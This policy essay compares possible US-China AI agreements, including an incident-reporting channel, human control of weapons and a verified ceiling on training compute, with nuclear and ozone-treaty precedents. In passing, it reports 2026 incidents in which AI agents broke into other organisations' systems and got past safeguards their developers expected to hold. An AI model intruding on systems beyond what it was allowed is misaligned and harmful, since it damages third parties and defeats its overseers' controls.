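In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which differ mainly in wording, since the White House now calls AI "super intelligence". The two countries also set up a regular dialogue, which was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The details of the warning channel were still unsettled when Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

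Such a channel could prevent a misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese network by accident, the Chinese government might take it for a deliberate attack. A quick message could explain what had happened, as President Johnson's did in 1967 when American aircraft flew towards the *Liberty*. Neither government would have to give anything up, which makes this much easier than most arms control.

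Nobody can send a message until they know what to report. Radar operators can see a missile launch within minutes. OpenAI, according to its own report, did not realise that its agents had probably broken into another company's systems in July 2026 until about a week after the intrusion ended. Companies will usually know before their governments do, so each country would need a rule that requires them to report incidents and defines what counts as one. Ortega, whose work Hatz reviews, recommends that developers decide in advance which events they must report.

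Embarrassment could keep governments from reporting incidents. Suppose that reporting an incident does a government 2 units of harm, while being caught hiding it does 6. The government should report only if it thinks the chance of being caught is more than one in three. Victims often detect an intrusion into their own computers, but outsiders seldom learn of a failure that never leaves a laboratory. The agreement would therefore work best for incidents that have already crossed a border, as the radiation from Chernobyl had. It would leave out many near-misses that other developers could learn from. Confidential reporting can help with those. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report safety problems, including their own mistakes, to NASA with some protection from punishment.

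The other government must also believe the message, but a state that had ordered a cyberattack could falsely blame a runaway AI. Technical records would make the explanation more convincing, but they might reveal how the company's systems work.

Tensions between China and the United States have disrupted crisis channels before. Beijing suspended a hotline in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. The two governments agreed to restore it in November 2023 but used it little. Defence officials from both countries began talks on crisis communication in Washington in early November 2026. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for regular contact before a crisis, and the regular meetings under the 1972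 naval agreement support that advice.

### People in charge of weapons

In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen two years later on a broader principle, that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xi himself said, more generally, that the two countries should make sure AI always remains under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

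Governments would give up little by agreeing to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, because no leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war without permission. But such an agreement is almost impossible to verify. An inspector could see an officer at a desk but couldn't tell whether the officer was making a decision or just approving a computer's recommendation. In the nuclear near-misses, people were useful when they had other information or time to doubt the warning. If AI shortened the time for a decision to a few seconds, a government could keep a person involved and still lose most of that protection.

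### A limit on large training runs

Limiting how powerful AI systems become would require far more of everyone. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide ceiling on the number of calculations, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), that a developer may use to train a model. They prefer this to tests for dangerous abilities because a test can miss a danger that nobody thought of, and because a ceiling applies before the model exists. One of them is from PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI.

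They mention 10²⁵ FLOP as a possible starting point, though developers passed that level years ago. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 100 days on 29,000 of Nvidia's H100s, a widely used AI chip. This assumes each chip runs at 40 per cent of its peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second.

Chips are easier to control than software. As with CFCs, production is concentrated: Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print their finest features. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a worldwide registry that follows each chip from the factory to its user. Even a small error in it could matter. If a country had 5 million chips and could account for them only to within 1 per cent, 50,000 might be missing, more than enough for the example run.

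Inspectors would also have to know what the chips were doing. From outside, a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one answering customers' questions, just as a satellite can count missiles but not the warheads inside them. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest building limits into the hardware. A chip might stop working unless its owner got a new licence, or connect only to a fixed group of other chips so that nobody could assemble a huge cluster. They admit that some of this technology is not ready. A device that reported only the total number of calculations would be especially useful, because governments and companies might accept it without fearing that inspectors would steal the model.

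Researchers disagree about how well AI verification could work. According to Hatz, Baker thinks it could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if people develop the methods early. Sastry and colleagues warn that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material. They add that a leaked copy of a trained model could defeat controls on chips, because whoever had it would not need to train one.

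A fixed ceiling would also become less useful every year, as researchers learn to get the same performance from fewer calculations. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the number needed was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 29,000 chips today would take about 3,600 in two years and 450 in four. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts revise the ceiling regularly, as the ozone treaty's members revised theirs. But smaller clusters are easier to hide, and each cut would bring more companies and universities under the rules, so an agreement that began with a few decisive actors could end up having to supervise thousands.

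Nobody knows where to put the ceiling, either. Suppose a developer thinks the danger begins somewhere between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ FLOP, and that each tenfold step is equally likely to contain the starting point. From 10²⁶, a tenfold increase in compute would carry a 25 per cent risk of crossing it, but a 10 per cent increase would carry only about a 1 per cent risk. The developer could judge each small increase to be worth its risk even if the total increase is not. In the laboratory games, groups usually failed to cooperate when they were this unsure about a threshold.

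The United States and China would also disagree about how to set the limit. The United States would keep its lead if every country had to stop at its present level, while China could catch up if all had the same higher ceiling. Hatz cites the argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that rivals would react similarly to an AI agreement that preserved it.

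American export controls may be making a future limit harder to negotiate. The United States restricted China's remote access to advanced chips again on 16 November. Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they could still buy, because China was trying to build its own. If it succeeds, an agreement would have to cover a second supply of chips. A country could escape the ozone treaty's trade restrictions by meeting its limits. Under O'Keefe's proposal "Chips for Peace", which Hatz also reviews, states that regulated frontier AI would share its benefits and limit what they supplied to states that stayed out. That would be closer to the ozone model than the export controls are, provided China could join on terms it considered fair.

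The table applies the tests from the earlier comparison to both proposals.

| | Agreement to report incidents | Verified limit on training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Type of problem | Mostly coordination | Mutual restraint |
| Decisive actors | Two governments at first, a few developers | Two governments, chipmakers, a growing number of developers |
| Cost of acting | Low | Very high for the leaders |
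| Substitute | Not needed | Smaller or more specialised models, for some uses |
| Checking on others | Hard for incidents inside laboratories | Moderate for chips, hard for what they compute |
| Warning event | Break-ins by AI agents in 2026 | The same, but they did not show where the danger begins |
| Closest precedents | Nuclear hotline, Chernobyl notification convention | Ozone treaty, nuclear arms treaties |
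| Main weakness | Silence or disbelief in a crisis | Falling computing needs and an unknown threshold |

Governments could probably agree to the reporting agreement soon, but it would do little to slow a race. The training limit could do much more, but AI training has no equivalent of the cheap substitutes that made the ozone treaty possible, or of the stable, countable objects that helped nuclear inspectors. Governments might accept the limit after an event much more frightening than those of 2026, especially if someone had already tested how to verify compliance.

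### The case against restraint

Many people think a limit would be unnecessary or do more harm than good. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent has argued that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American companies to keep their lead. This is a serious objection to one country slowing down alone, since the more cautious side might lose the lead to the less cautious one. It is a weaker objection to a limit that both sides could verify.

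In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to adopt new tools. They think this would give people time to keep AI under control with familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and fail-safes. They also think that rules to stop dangerous AI from spreading cannot be enforced and would concentrate power in a few companies, so they prefer to make society more resilient to misuse.

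The incidents of 2026 provide evidence for both sides. AI agents got past barriers that their developers expected to hold, which should reduce confidence in ordinary safeguards. But engineers closed the gaps they found within weeks, as they would after a normal security failure. Resilience is useful whichever side is right, because some models will spread whatever governments do. It helps less against a disaster from which people could not recover, and the two sides disagree most about whether a future system could cause one.

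Restraint also has downsides that are easy to overlook. Suppose a year's delay in AI held back medical research, and a million people died as a result. With a world population of 8 billion, the delay would save more lives than were lost if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than 1 in 8,000. Even so small a reduction would require developers to do more than wait, because waiting alone would only postpone the risk. If factories kept making chips during the pause, developers could also restart with a sudden jump in computing power, leaving less time to notice problems.

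Safety rules can also protect established companies from competition. Baker Botts reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the American competition and consumer agency, warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for an anti-competitive "moat". It is reasonable to be suspicious when large developers ask for regulation, but governments have to judge a rule by its effects, whoever asks for it. DuPont had commercial reasons for supporting limits on CFCs, and the limits were still worth having.

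Some researchers accept the danger but doubt that states would keep an agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues instead propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", modelled on nuclear deterrence. Each great power would threaten to sabotage the others' AI facilities if they sought dominance through a superhuman system. This would need no treaty, but a government would have to know when a rival was getting close to building one, and if it guessed wrong, it might start the conflict it was trying to prevent.

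### Do the analogies mislead?

Vermeer, who works at RAND, does not think that any past technology is a full guide to AI, and he recommends different models for different futures. If dangerous AI remains expensive and depends on equipment that governments can track, nuclear controls are a useful model. If AI turns out to pose little danger, governments can leave most decisions to technical communities, as they did with the internet. If AI is dangerous but cheap to build, he suggests following genetic engineering, where scientists and trusted public bodies developed common norms.

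This is more useful than asking whether AI is like nuclear weapons, but AI may not stay in one category. If the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling, a dangerous model could at first be expensive enough to build that nuclear-style controls would work, then become cheap a few years later. Governments would then need professional norms and good defences in place before controls on chips stopped working.

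Vermeer also predicted in 2024 that a moratorium would fail without agreement on the risks. He pointed out that many signatories of a 2023 open letter calling for a pause had themselves ignored it, and he thought a serious incident might change the outcome. The events of 2026 partly support his view. After AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, OpenAI paused and the heads of leading companies spoke of slowing down, but they did not agree to halt together.

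The nuclear comparison attracts the most criticism. Hatz reports objections that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, whereas AI is useful throughout the economy and is developed mostly by private companies. AI also changes faster than international agencies usually do, and nothing has produced a shared understanding of its dangers the way the bombing of Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons. Critics of an "IAEA for AI" add that the nuclear agency has struggled with enforcement and that software is much harder to monitor than uranium.

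Hatz replies that comparing two technologies can be useful even when they differ, because the comparison can supply concepts such as deterrence, help people avoid plans that failed, or make ambitious proposals seem worth discussing. This is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but it sets a low standard, since any comparison passes if both similarities and differences count as useful. An analogy deserves more weight when it explains why something worked and the same cause is present in AI. For example, concentrated production helped the ozone treaty because governments had few manufacturers to regulate, and for now advanced chips also have few manufacturers.

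Wasil and colleagues studied five security arrangements and recommend strong verification, technical experts who can keep up with new developments, and benefits for countries that join. They also suggest reserving some influence for the leading AI powers, as the IAEA does by setting aside 13 of its 35 board seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology. These suggestions are reasonable, but they come from agreements that governments managed to reach, so they are more useful for designing a treaty than for persuading governments to agree to one.

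The Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, which coordinates controls on exports of weapons and of technology with both civilian and military uses, is especially relevant to AI. Its members update the control lists by consensus, and Russia has blocked changes since it invaded Ukraine, so other members have introduced controls outside the arrangement. A list of dangerous AI chips or models could go out of date within months, so an AI agreement would need something like the ozone treaty's binding majority votes. However, the United States and China are unlikely to join if other countries could outvote them.
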